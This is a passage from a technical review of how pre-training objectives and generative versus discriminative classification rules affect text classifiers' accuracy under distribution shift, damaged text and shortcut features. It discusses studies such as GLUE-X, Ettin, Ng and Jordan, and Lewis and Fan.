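On the five tasks, T5 no longer does better than RoBERTa. T5-large and RoBERTa-large both decay by 9.8 percent. T5-small still decays less than DistilBERT, by 11.1 percent against 13.1, but its lead is smaller. The discriminative models now decay less on average than the generative ones, by 11.0 percent against 11.4, whereas over all eight tasks they decayed more.

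The labelled data is therefore a plausible reason for part of T5's advantage. A version of T5 pre-trained only on unlabelled text would test this, but GLUE-X doesn't include one. T5's developers compared the two kinds of pre-training on GLUE and got an average of 83.3 without the labelled tasks and 83.1 with them. Those are ID scores, and the experiment had no OOD tests, so it doesn't show whether the labelled tasks improve OOD accuracy.

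### ELECTRA's discriminative pre-training

Under the broad definition of generative pre-training, ELECTRA is the only model family in GLUE-X with a discriminative pre-training task. Its results over all eight tasks are inconsistent across model sizes. ELECTRA-large has the lowest relative decay of all 19 models, while ELECTRA-small ranks ninth and ELECTRA-base fifteenth.

Much of ELECTRA-large's overall lead comes from CoLA. Its OOD average is 1.8 points higher than T5-large's, and CoLA accounts for 1.4 of those points. The exam questions in CoLA's OOD test resemble ELECTRA's pre-training because both require a model to spot words that were wrongly filled in. That may explain why ELECTRA-small scores higher on the exam test (22.5) than BERT-large (16.8), which has 25 times as many weights. But ELECTRA-base scores slightly lower than RoBERTa-base (21.2 against 22.8), so the similarity doesn't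 always help.

The paraphrase tasks have the opposite effect. ELECTRA-base and ELECTRA-small score below 60 on MRPC's OOD tests, lower than BERT-base. Without CoLA and the paraphrase tasks, all three ELECTRA models decay by 9.6 to 9.9 percent, and ELECTRA-small, with 13 million weights, loses as little as RoBERTa-large and T5-large.

This is the clearest sign in GLUE-X that a pre-training objective might affect the loss of accuracy, and it favours the discriminative one. The evidence is still weak, because leaving out tasks after seeing the scores makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. ELECTRA-base's ID score on SST-2 also looks too low. It is 91.5, compared with 92.9 for BERT-base, although ELECTRA-base is well ahead on most other tasks. A low ID score makes the gap between ID and OOD scores look smaller.

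Yang and colleagues also checked whether models rely on the same words as people. They removed words from reviews, measured how much the classifier's output changed, and compared the most influential words with those annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The F1 overlap was 17.7 to 20.5 for the ELECTRA models and 13.1 to 14.1 for GPT-2. But RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap, 11.5, and the third-highest OOD average. For natural language inference, the overlap was between 30.9 and 35.0 for all 19 models. So overlap with the annotators' words doesn't explain which models do well on OOD text.

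### Damaged text

Some researchers test robustness by altering in-distribution (ID) text instead of collecting text from another source. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) tests three models on GLUE texts altered in eight ways, such as dropping nouns or verbs, swapping words, adding irrelevant words and changing one character in ten. GPT-2 was the most robust, ahead of T5-base and BERT-base.

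They define robustness as the score on damaged text divided by the score on clean text. A robustness of 0.9 is therefore a relative decay of 10 percent. Multiplying it by the clean score shows how well each model actually did on the damaged text:

| Task and damage | BERT-base | GPT-2 | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, changed characters | 93.5 → 78.5 | 91.3 → 78.5 | 93.6 → 78.6 |
| QQP, changed characters | 88.8 → 78.1 | 87.7 → 83.3 | 88.7 → 83.4 |
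| MRPC, changed characters | 83.1 → 35.7 | 72.1 → 69.9 | 85.9 → 55.8 |
| STS-B, changed characters | 84.9 → 49.2 | 70.2 → 36.5 | 86.4 → 49.2 |
| RTE, dropped nouns | 64.1 → 53.8 | 56.7 → 57.3 | 65.6 → 58.4 |

On SST-2, the three models end up equally accurate. GPT-2 gets the best robustness score (0.86 against 0.84) only because it started lower.

RTE shows the same problem in a more extreme form. GPT-2's accuracy on clean text is 56.7 percent, and guessing gives about 50, so its accuracy has almost no room to fall. GPT-2 has a perfect robustness score on RTE, yet T5 is still more accurate on the damaged text.

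GPT-2's large lead over BERT on MRPC may not show that it is more robust. About two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always predicted *paraphrase* would score almost as well as GPT-2. BERT's 35.7 percent is close to the score for always predicting *not a paraphrase*. Garbled spelling makes two sentences look less alike, which may have pushed BERT towards that answer. If so, the garbling left GPT-2's predictions unchanged because GPT-2, unlike BERT, was hardly comparing the sentences.

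Corrupting a sentence can also change its correct label. Dropping the verb from "The plot drags" leaves "The plot", which is not an acceptable sentence, but the CoLA test still labels it acceptable. GPT-2 retains 24 percent of its CoLA score when verbs are missing and BERT only 5 percent. GPT-2 may do better on this test because it is less sensitive to the missing verbs.

GPT-2's advantage on QQP is harder to dismiss, because GPT-2 starts about level with BERT and ends 5 points ahead. But T5 does equally well there. The models' training also differed, because Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT classifiers that others had fine-tuned.

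*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tests event detection on Bangla news text with spelling errors and speech recognition errors. It also finds that encoders lose more from noise than generative language models do, although they score higher on clean text. The large version of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, lost an average of 11.4 points of macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels). Adding noisy examples to the training data removed much of the encoders' disadvantage, so part of it came from training on clean text alone. The models also differed in other ways besides their type of pre-training.

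Kasa and colleagues found the opposite when they dropped and substituted words. Encoders were more robust than GPT-style models trained on the full data. However, the GPT-style models also used the generative labelling rule, which the next section covers.

### A logic test with unfamiliar words

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers on texts that differ from the training data in vocabulary and difficulty. Each text lists some facts and rules, and the classifier decides whether a conclusion follows. For example, if the facts are "Batman is kind" and "Batman is generous", and the rules are that anyone kind and generous is helpful and anyone helpful is friendly, then "Batman is friendly" follows.

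The researchers fine-tuned models on 40,000 such problems, which needed up to seven steps of reasoning. One test used ordinary words but needed up to eleven steps. The other replaced the words with random strings such as "a#d}", which should not affect a model that has learned the logic.

| Model | Architecture | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 71% | 61% |
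| BART-base | Encoder and decoder | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5-base | Encoder and decoder | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder | 73% | 53% |

(Flan-T5 is a version of T5 with further training on instructions.)

Roy and colleagues expected models with an encoder to do better. An encoder can combine all the facts and rules in each layer, while a decoder reads them in order and may process a rule before the facts the rule depends on. BERT's result fits this expectation, but BART and Flan-T5 also have encoders, and they lost 19 and 22 points on random strings, about the same as Qwen3's 20.

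Much of Qwen3's 73 percent accuracy on ordinary words may come from favouring one label, since its AUROC was 0.50, the value for guessing. The comparison with BERT-base also doesn't isolate the effect of the type of pre-training, because Qwen3 has about 15 times as many weights and had different pre-training data.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

The Ettin models from Weller and colleagues remove most of these differences. There are six pairs, each with one encoder and one decoder, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion weights. Both models in a pair have the same number of layers, the same training text and the same training recipe, and differ only in pre-training task and attention pattern.

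Weller and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds on MNLI:

| Weights | Encoder accuracy | Decoder accuracy | Encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5% | 77.6% | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0% | 83.9% | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2% | 85.6% | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3% | 88.2% | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8% | 89.9% | 1.9 |

The encoder scores higher than the decoder at every size, and the encoder with 400 million weights beats the decoder with 1 billion. Further training on the encoder's task, filling in blanks, didn't help the larger decoders catch up. After another 50 billion tokens of this training, the decoder with 400 million weights scored 87.6 percent, slightly less than before.

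These are ID scores, and the comparison of pairs includes no tests on text from a different source than the training data. If the usual trend holds, the encoders would also be more accurate on OOD text because their ID accuracy is higher. The MNLI scores can't show whether they would lose less accuracy.

Ettin would suit such a test well, since the models and their training data are public. But about 1 percent of the tokens in the main training phase, and 5 percent in the last, come from FLAN, a collection of labelled tasks written as instructions. Both models in a pair saw the same examples, so the comparison would stay fair, but a researcher would have to check that FLAN doesn't contain the OOD test sets. T5's data, for example, contained QQP.

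In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of pre-training by training models of up to 1 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, some by filling in blanks and some by predicting the next token. They then fine-tuned all the models using context from both directions, and repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds.

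Among models with 1 billion weights, those pre-trained to fill in blanks beat those pre-trained to predict the next word by only 0.4 points on SST-2 but by 12.5 on MNLI. The MNLI gap is far larger than Ettin's. Fine-tuning stopped after at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 8 percent of MNLI. That may be too little for a model pre-trained to use only the preceding words to learn to use context from both sides.

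The better objective also depends on how long pre-training lasts. After 5,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter model that predicted the next token averaged 78.6 percent on three classification tasks, while the one that filled in blanks averaged 72.5 percent. After 40,000 steps, the model that filled in blanks led by 86.4 percent to 83.5. Switching from next-token prediction to filling in blanks partway through worked better than filling in blanks throughout. Weller and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes from the short training, because a model learns from every token when it predicts the next one, but only from the missing tokens when it fills in blanks.

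Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested classification only on ID text, but they tested transfer in document search. They fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which has Bing queries, then tested on Natural Questions, which has Google queries answered from Wikipedia, and on MLDR, a set of long documents. They report NDCG@10, which measures how well a model ranks relevant documents in its first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

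| Weights | Pre-training task | MS MARCO (ID) | Gap on Natural Questions | Gap on MLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | Fill in blanks | 89.35 | 7.9 | 32.8 |
| 210 million | Next token | 86.45 | 4.4 | 36.5 |
| 610 million | Fill in blanks | 91.65 | 4.9 | 31.4 |
| 610 million | Next token | 89.88 | 4.3 | 36.7 |
| 1 billion | Fill in blanks | 91.45 | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| 1 billion | Next token | 90.85 | 2.1 | 34.4 |

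Next-token models lost less on Natural Questions and more on long documents. The difference is clearly larger than the variation between seeds at all three model sizes on long documents, but only for the smallest models on Natural Questions. If classification behaves like search, the better pre-training task may depend on the kind of shift.

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares the other two architectures at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion weights. Its out-of-domain test measures how well the models predict text, and the results follow the same trend as on familiar text. Letting the 8-billion-weight decoder attend to its input in both directions during fine-tuning raised its average score on later tasks from 58.3 to 63.0, above the 59.7 of the model with an encoder. The decoder's pre-training task was the same in both cases, so some of the differences that researchers attribute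 to pre-training may come from the attention pattern used in fine-tuning.

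## Two ways to pick a label: scoring the label or scoring the text

A classifier can choose a label by estimating how probable the text is given each label. Comparing BERT and GPT-2 with classification heads doesn't test whether this approach works better. Statisticians have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly with training and test data from the same source. Their results suggest that scoring the text helps when labelled examples are scarce but often lowers accuracy when they are plentiful.

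Some researchers also expect text scoring to help under distribution shift. In theory, it helps when label frequencies change, but a simple correction gives discriminative classifiers the same benefit.

### The two rules

A discriminative classifier picks the label y with the highest p(y|x). A generative classifier picks the label with the highest p(x|y) p(y). The factor p(y), called the prior, is how common the label is, and one can estimate it by counting labels in the training data. Bayes' rule connects the two:

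p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

p(x) is the same for every label, so dividing by it doesn't change which label scores highest. With exact probabilities, the two rules would always pick the same label. But classifiers learn approximations, and the two training objectives lead to different approximations. Discriminative training raises log p(y|x), which rewards only what helps to tell the labels apart. Generative training raises log p(x|y) + log p(y), which rewards predicting every word of a review, including words that express no opinion.

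Generative text classifiers are older than Transformers. The 2015 paper *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* describes a recurrent network that writes reviews and infers a text's label from the probability it assigns to the text under each label.

A decoder such as GPT-2 can work this way if each training text has a label token in front of it. (Li and colleagues reserve a special token for each label and use it in place of the usual start-of-text token.) To classify a new text, one runs the network once for each label and adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens:

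log p(x|y) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | y, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Take the review "Slow but wonderful.", with four tokens and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability after *positive* | Log | Probability after *negative* | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.008 | −4.83 |
| but | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| wonderful | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| . | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Whole text | 0.0000024 | −12.94 | 0.00000096 | −13.86 |

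The review is improbable after either label, as almost any particular sentence would be, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The text is 2.5 times as probable after *positive* as after the other label. "Slow" divides this ratio by 4, "but" and "wonderful" multiply it by about 1.7 and 6, and the full stop leaves it unchanged. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that the review is positive is 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent.

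A pre-trained model can also score a text after a prompt that names the label, without any fine-tuning, as a later section describes.

### Putting the label last

In the pseudo-generative variant, the label token comes after the text, so the decoder learns the joint log-probability as log p(x) + log p(y|x). To classify "Slow but wonderful.", the network reads the review once and predicts the next token. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.65 and "negative" 0.26. Counting only these two labels, the review is again positive, with a probability of 71 percent. The calculation leaves out the probabilities of the review's own tokens, because the network predicts them before it reaches the label. Predicting text affects the result only through what the network learned from it in training.

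Classification takes much more computation when the label comes before the text. If the label comes last, the decoder needs one forward pass (one run of the network over the text), like a classifier with a head. With the label first, it needs one pass per label, so each text in DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles with 14 labels, takes 14 passes. Kasa and colleagues point out that these passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

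Learning to predict text also makes training slower. In the same experiments, 12-layer encoders with a head took 2 to 5 hours to train, depending on the dataset, and decoders took 5 to 10 hours on the same hardware.

Scoring the text may also make predictions less stable. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) tested the same classifiers on the same texts, changing only the technical settings. Storing numbers in a shorter format changed about 1 percent of the labels from a label-first GPT-2 classifier and none from a BERT classifier with a head. This may be because small rounding errors add up over the tokens of a text.

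### Faster learning, higher final error

The oldest results compare simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression, the discriminative version, turns this sum into p(y|x). BERT's classification head does the same with the entries of BERT's final vector.

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis, a generative method that models the features under each label as normally distributed. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to do equally well. This result assumes that the features are normally distributed under each label, so the generative method's model of the data is correct.

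Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped this assumption. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent of each other given the label:

p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|y) × … × p(xₙ|y)

For text, each feature might record whether a certain word occurs. Naive Bayes then only has to count how many positive and how many negative reviews contain each word.

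With unlimited training data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. Both separate the labels with a linear boundary, and the discriminative method in the proof of this result finds the linear boundary with the fewest errors. Naive Bayes may find a worse one because it treats features as independent, and real features are not. For example, a review that contains "special" often contains "effects" too, but naive Bayes counts the two words as separate evidence.

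However, naive Bayes can approach its final error with far fewer examples. With n yes-or-no features and two labels, it estimates 2n probabilities. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, with m training examples for each label, the chance that any of these estimates is off by more than ε is at most

4n × exp(−2ε²m)

This chance grows in proportion to the number of features but shrinks exponentially as examples are added. With 1,000 features, about 2,260 examples per label are enough to keep all estimates within 0.05 with 95 percent certainty. With a million features, about 3,640 are enough. The required number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas for logistic regression it can grow in direct proportion.

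Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate labels, because naive Bayes adds up n terms and small errors can accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore add conditions, which are met if, for example, a fixed share of the features carry information about the label and the features don't depend too much on one another. The evidence for the correct label then outgrows the accumulated error.

They predicted that naive Bayes would do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones, a pattern known as the "two regimes". Their results on 15 small datasets, none made up of running text, mostly matched this prediction. In a few, logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes, which they attributed to a lack of training data.

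### Does the pattern hold in general?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and doubted that the two regimes are reliable. They objected that naive Bayes assumes independent features while logistic regression does not, so a difference between the two could come from that assumption instead of from the choice between modeling p(x|y) and p(y|x).

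They tested this on the eight datasets with continuous features. The two regimes appeared in all eight when the generative classifier assumed the features were independent. When it could model correlations between features, the regimes appeared in six, and it was about as accurate as logistic regression on larger training sets. On the seven datasets with discrete features, where the generative classifier was naive Bayes, the regimes appeared in only three.

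When simulated data followed the generative model, the generative classifier did best at every training size, with no sign of a higher final error. When the simulated data were strongly skewed, logistic regression usually did better, and there was no convincing evidence that the generative classifier learned faster. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice depends on whether one is more confident in one's model of p(y|x) or of p(x, y). This is a serious difficulty for text, because nobody has an exact model of how people write reviews.

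*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to more than two labels and to logistic regression as people actually train it. Ng and Jordan's proof had assumed that training directly minimises the number of errors, which is impractical. The contrast between log n and n still held in the extended theory.

They also tested it on features from seven pre-trained image networks, whose weights they left unchanged. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster than logistic regression in all 14 comparisons, but was more accurate on small training sets in only about half of them. A classifier that approaches its final error quickly can still be less accurate at every training set size if that final error is high.

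These results are about how many examples a classifier needs to do well on more data from the same source, not about distribution shift.

### When label frequencies change

Generative classifiers have a theoretical advantage when labels become more or less common but the texts within each label stay the same, because p(x|y) is still correct and only the prior p(y) needs replacing.

Suppose the classifier in the example above learned from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and then has to label the complaints page from the first section, where only one review in ten is positive. "Slow but wonderful." is still 2.5 times as probable after *positive*, but the odds are now

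2.5 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.28

so the probability that it is positive falls from 71 to 22 percent, and the predicted label changes to *negative*.

Discriminative classifiers can use the same correction. If p′(y) is the new frequency of a label, then

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × p′(y) / p(y)

The ∝ sign means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. A discriminative classifier that gives the review a 71 percent chance of being positive gets 0.71 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14 for *positive* and 0.29 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.51 for *negative*. After scaling, the probability of *positive* is 22 percent, as before.

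The formula for logistic regression in Xue and Titterington's paper shows why this works:

log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=2|x)] = log [p(y=1) / p(y=2)] + log [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=2)] = β₀ + βᵀx

The label frequencies contribute only a constant term, so adjusting β₀ can account for a change in them without changing any feature's weight β. On the complaints page, β₀ falls by log 9, or about 2.2.

Correcting either kind of classifier requires the label frequencies in the new source. An iterative procedure can estimate them without labelled texts from that source. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects every prediction, and takes the average corrected probability of each label as its new frequency. It then repeats the correction with the new frequencies until they stop changing noticeably.

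Both also need accurate probabilities. If an overconfident classifier gives "Slow but wonderful." a 99 percent chance of being positive, correcting for label frequencies only lowers it to 92 percent, and the label stays wrong. The detector of AI-written text that Shen and colleagues trained on MAGE gave almost every text an extreme score, so the same correction would change few of its decisions. Generative classifiers can be overconfident too, as naive Bayes often is because it counts related words as separate evidence.

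### When the domain changes

A new domain changes the texts within each label, so the argument for keeping p(x|y) no longer applies. A network trained on film reviews learns what favourable film reviews look like. "The battery drains fast but the screen is gorgeous" is a favourable phone review, but the network would assign it a low probability given either label.

That low probability would do no harm if it were equally low for both labels, because it would cancel out in the ratio. But phone reviews are full of words that are rare in film reviews, and the ratio for a rare word is based on very little data. Suppose "battery" occurs once in the negative film reviews and never in the positive ones, and the two sets are the same size. Naive Bayes usually adds one to every count to avoid zero probabilities. The counts would then be two and one, so "battery" would double the odds of *negative*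 because of a single review.

Long texts make the problem worse because small errors multiply. The IMDb training reviews that Kasa and colleagues used average 314 tokens. If unfamiliar wording made each token 1 percent more probable after *negative*, a review of that length would become about 23 times as probable after *negative*.

There is also a theoretical argument for discriminative classifiers, which is that the true p(y|x) may stay the same when the subject changes. For example, a sentence that praises a phone's screen is favourable wherever it appears. However, a classifier trained only on film reviews has had little chance to learn p(y|x) for sentences about phones. Neither rule is guaranteed to stay accurate under this kind of shift.

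The same goes for shortcuts. If favourable reviews mention Spielberg less often, p(x|y) changes along with p(y|x). Generative training might still make a classifier rely less on his name, and the next section covers experiments on this question.

### Recurrent networks

In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) tested both rules on text using LSTMs. Their discriminative classifier averages the LSTM's hidden states over the whole text and predicts a label from the average. Their generative classifier predicts each word from the preceding words and a vector representing the label. One generative version shares most of its weights across labels, and another trains a separate network for each label.

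When trained on the full datasets, the discriminative LSTM was more accurate than the generative LSTM on all six, beating the version with shared weights by 1.5 to 6.9 points. LSTMs don't assume that words are independent, so that assumption alone can't explain why generative classifiers end up with higher error.

The researchers then trained on 5, 20, 100 or 1,000 examples per label. The generative LSTM with shared weights did best in almost all cases on five of the six datasets, all except AG News. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, published in 2019, reports a similar pattern. Its generative classifier usually did better than the discriminative one on small training sets and worse on large ones. It also did worse on the very smallest sets, which for one set of Yelp reviews had only 10 and 40 examples in total.

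Yogatama and colleagues expected that faster learning would also make generative classifiers more robust to distribution shift, and they ran two kinds of test. In the continual-learning test, the classifier learns one label at a time and can't go back to examples of earlier labels. These are the accuracies of the discriminative LSTM and the generative LSTM with shared weights:

| Dataset | Number of labels | Discriminative, all labels together | Generative, all labels together | Discriminative, one label at a time | Generative, one label at a time |
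|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 92.6% | 88.2% | 57.2% | 86.4% |
| AG News | 4 | 92.1% | 90.6% | 40.5% | 90.2% |
| Yelp, one to five stars | 5 | 59.6% | 52.7% | 20.0% | 51.4% |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 68.5% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 98.7% | 95.4% | 8.3% | 95.7% |

The discriminative classifier did about as badly as guessing on several datasets. During each stage, all its training examples have the same label, so it can reduce its training loss by always predicting that label. Adjusting the learning rate and freezing parts of the network didn't solve the problem.

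The comparison gives the generative classifier an advantage, though, because its shared weights were trained on all the texts in the dataset, without labels, and then frozen before the test began. For each new label, it had to learn only a label vector and a set of word preferences. The version with separate networks avoids forgetting even more simply, because learning a new label doesn't change the networks for the old ones.

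In the zero-shot test, the researchers removed all examples of one label from the training data. For that label, the classifier had only a word vector for the name, such as "sports", learned from other text. The discriminative LSTM never predicted the missing label, while the generative LSTM predicted it rarely but usually correctly, finding about 1 percent of the texts with that label.

To improve this result, the researchers added the texts that the generative LSTM had assigned to the missing label to its training data and trained it further. The model then identified 83 percent of the sports articles in AG News, but only 0.4 percent of the health questions in Yahoo. Across the four datasets, the researchers removed 33 labels one at a time, and the model identified more than half of the relevant texts for 15 of them. They acknowledge that a discriminative classifier could also do well with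 the same extra examples.

Both tests introduce new labels, whereas a test on out-of-distribution text keeps the old ones. A classifier can adapt well to a new label and still fail on reviews of an unfamiliar product. The results therefore offer little support for the claim that generative classifiers are generally more robust to distribution shift.

One further experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar text. A generative classifier can calculate how probable a text is overall:

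p(x) = Σ_y p(x|y) p(y)

When Yogatama and colleagues left one of the four AG News labels out of training, articles with that label tended to get a lower p(x) than articles with the other three. A user could therefore treat a low p(x) as a sign of unfamiliar text, even if it doesn't help to find the right label.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Kasa and colleagues updated the comparison in 2025 with 2,835 training runs. They tested every combination of nine datasets, seven amounts of training data, three model sizes and five kinds of classifier, using three random seeds for each. The datasets cover sentiment, news, emotions and hate speech, and the training sets ranged from 128 examples to all the available data.

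All the models started from random weights, because pre-training would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the classification method. The five kinds were:

- an encoder with a classification head, which is discriminative;
- a decoder with the label first, which is generative;
- a decoder with the label last, which is pseudo-generative;
- a BERT-style network that fills in a blank where the label should be, also pseudo-generative;
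- a diffusion model.

The diffusion model learns to restore texts with anywhere from a few to all of their tokens masked. Kasa and colleagues count it as generative because its training objective is a bound on the probability of the whole text. But it classifies by filling in a masked label, much like the BERT-style network. Only the label-first decoder picks a label by comparing p(x|y) across labels.

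The results, measured by an F1 score weighted by how common each label is, depended on both model size and the amount of data:

| Model size | Little training data | All training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first decoder and diffusion ahead of encoder | BERT-style network best |

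The two regimes appear in the larger models but not in the smallest, one-layer model, where generative classifiers had no advantage even with little data. One layer may be too small to learn both how people write and how to tell the labels apart.

The order of label and text mattered too. With little data, the label-first decoder usually did better than the label-last one and varied less between seeds. With all the data, the label-last decoder usually had higher in-distribution accuracy, and it also takes less compute to run.

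The success of the 12-layer BERT-style network challenges the idea that discriminative classifiers always do better on large datasets. Kasa and colleagues suggest that filling in blanks works like a built-in round of pre-training. If so, much of the advantage might disappear when the encoder is already pre-trained, as nearly all encoders in practical use are. The BERT-style networks also trained for longer, with 200 passes through the data compared with 30 for the encoders.

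Another choice may have hurt the label-first decoder's results. Kasa and colleagues compare labels by p(x|y) without the prior, which in effect assumes that all labels are equally common. In their hate-speech dataset, the most common label covers 77.5 percent of the training examples and the rarest 5.8 percent. Including the prior would have given the most common label 13 times the weight of the rarest.

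### Dropped and replaced words

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts, either by deleting random tokens or by replacing them with random ones. They used classifiers trained on all the data and recorded how much damage it took to lower the F1 score by 10 percent. A higher figure means a more robust classifier:

| Classifier | 12 layers, tokens dropped | 12 layers, tokens replaced | 6 layers, tokens dropped | 6 layers, tokens replaced |
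|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a head | 51.1% | 32.2% | 47.8% | 37.8% |
| Decoder, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| Decoder, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% | 51.1% | 21.1% |
| BERT-style, label filled in | 34.4% | 31.1% | 46.7% | 32.2% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 34.4% |

The 12-layer encoder could lose about half of its input before its score fell by a tenth, while the label-first decoder could lose only 37.8 percent. A likely reason is that the score the decoder computes for each label includes the probability of every token. A missing or random word makes the words after it harder to predict, which may change the two labels' scores by different amounts.

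Diffusion models did best in three of the four tests, which makes sense because they train on heavily masked text, but their lead over the encoder is small. All the figures are multiples of ten ninths, which suggests that the researchers raised the damage in steps of 10 percentage points and averaged the results over nine datasets. If so, the 12-layer diffusion model's lead on dropped tokens, 54.4 against 51.1 percent, comes from a total of three steps across the nine datasets.

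Replacing tokens hurt the label-last decoder most. Kasa and colleagues suggest this is because that decoder has to predict the label from a text full of random words, while the label-first decoder starts from a clean label and scores the text as a whole.

Generative classification looks worse in these tests than in the small-data results, but randomly damaged text is a poor substitute for text from a new source. A phone review contains no random words, and its sentences are as coherent as those of a film review. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to distribution shift.

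## Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A generative classifier learns to predict the whole text, so it has to keep learning even when a shortcut is enough to predict the label. Some researchers therefore expect it to rely less on shortcuts than a discriminative classifier does. Experiments with images support this, but the two main studies of text have conflicting results. Both use CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled *toxic* or *not toxic*, and part of the conflict seems to come from how readily each classifier labels a comment *toxic*.

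### Earlier tests on questions and sentence pairs

Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, made the argument for models that answer questions. If grass is green in every training picture, a model can answer "What colour is the grass?" without looking at the picture. Once a discriminative model is confident of "green", it learns little more from the question. Lewis and Fan instead trained a model to predict the question as well as the answer:

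p(q, a | c) = p(a | c) × p(q | a, c)

Here q is the question, a is the answer and c is the picture or document. To give the word "grass" a high probability, the model has to connect it with something in the picture, even when the answer is obvious.

They tested this by building training sets with a deliberate shortcut. Their source was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For one training set, they kept only questions whose answer is a person and whose passage names just one person, so a model could find the answer without reading the question. The test passages named several people. They built similar sets for numbers and dates. These are the percentages of answers that were exactly right:

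| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first number, date or person | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF (discriminative) | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet (discriminative) | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Generative model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The discriminative models did little better than the rule that picks the first candidate. The generative model clearly made more use of the question, but its training objective may not be the only reason. Each training set had only about 1,000 questions, and generative models often learn faster from small sets. Lewis and Fan don't report results for a training set of the same size without the shortcut, which would have shown how much this mattered. Their model also used word vectors from a language model trained on Wikipedia, which the standard versions of BiDAF and QANet don't use.

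The training was also partly discriminative. In the last step, Lewis and Fan trained the model to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to up to 99 other candidates. On the full SQuAD data, the model got 76.8 percent of answers exactly right. It got 72.3 percent without the discriminative step and 64.5 percent without the generative training.

The generative model's advantage was much smaller on a test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Its F1 score fell from 83.7 to 47.3, while QANet's fell from 83.8 to 45.2.

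Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied the same approach to sentence pairs. Their LSTM-based model, GenNLI, learns to predict the second sentence from the first sentence and the label, and its last training step is discriminative. "Robust" in the title refers to small training sets, wrong labels and uneven label frequencies. All the reported test data come from the same source as the training data, and a few trials on other sources showed no consistent trend.

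With 100 MNLI examples per label, GenNLI scored 49.0 percent and RoBERTa 42.7 percent. With the full training set, RoBERTa led 87.3 to 67.5. GenNLI also beat RoBERTa when Ding and colleagues flipped half the training labels in two-label tasks, but that comparison means little because randomly flipping half the labels leaves them with no information about the right answer.

The test with uneven labels is more relevant to CivilComments. Ding and colleagues removed 90 percent of the training examples for one MNLI label and left the test set unchanged. GenNLI lost 6 to 7 points, RoBERTa 4 to 5, and InferSent, a discriminative LSTM without RoBERTa's pre-training, 10 to 13. But GenNLI assumes that all labels are equally common, which is roughly true of the MNLI test set. InferSent learned the uneven training frequencies, and its predictions were not corrected for them. Some of GenNLI's advantage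 over InferSent may therefore come from its prior, p(y), rather than from its model of the text.

### Does the learning signal last?

Li and colleagues similarly argue that a generative classifier should eventually learn the features that determine the label, because it has to predict every word.

However, generative classifiers also learn shortcuts, because shortcuts are part of the text. One trained on film reviews will learn that Spielberg's name is more common in favourable ones, and this will affect its predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers give more weight to features that agree with the label more consistently. If so, the film review classifier would rely mainly on the words of praise or complaint.

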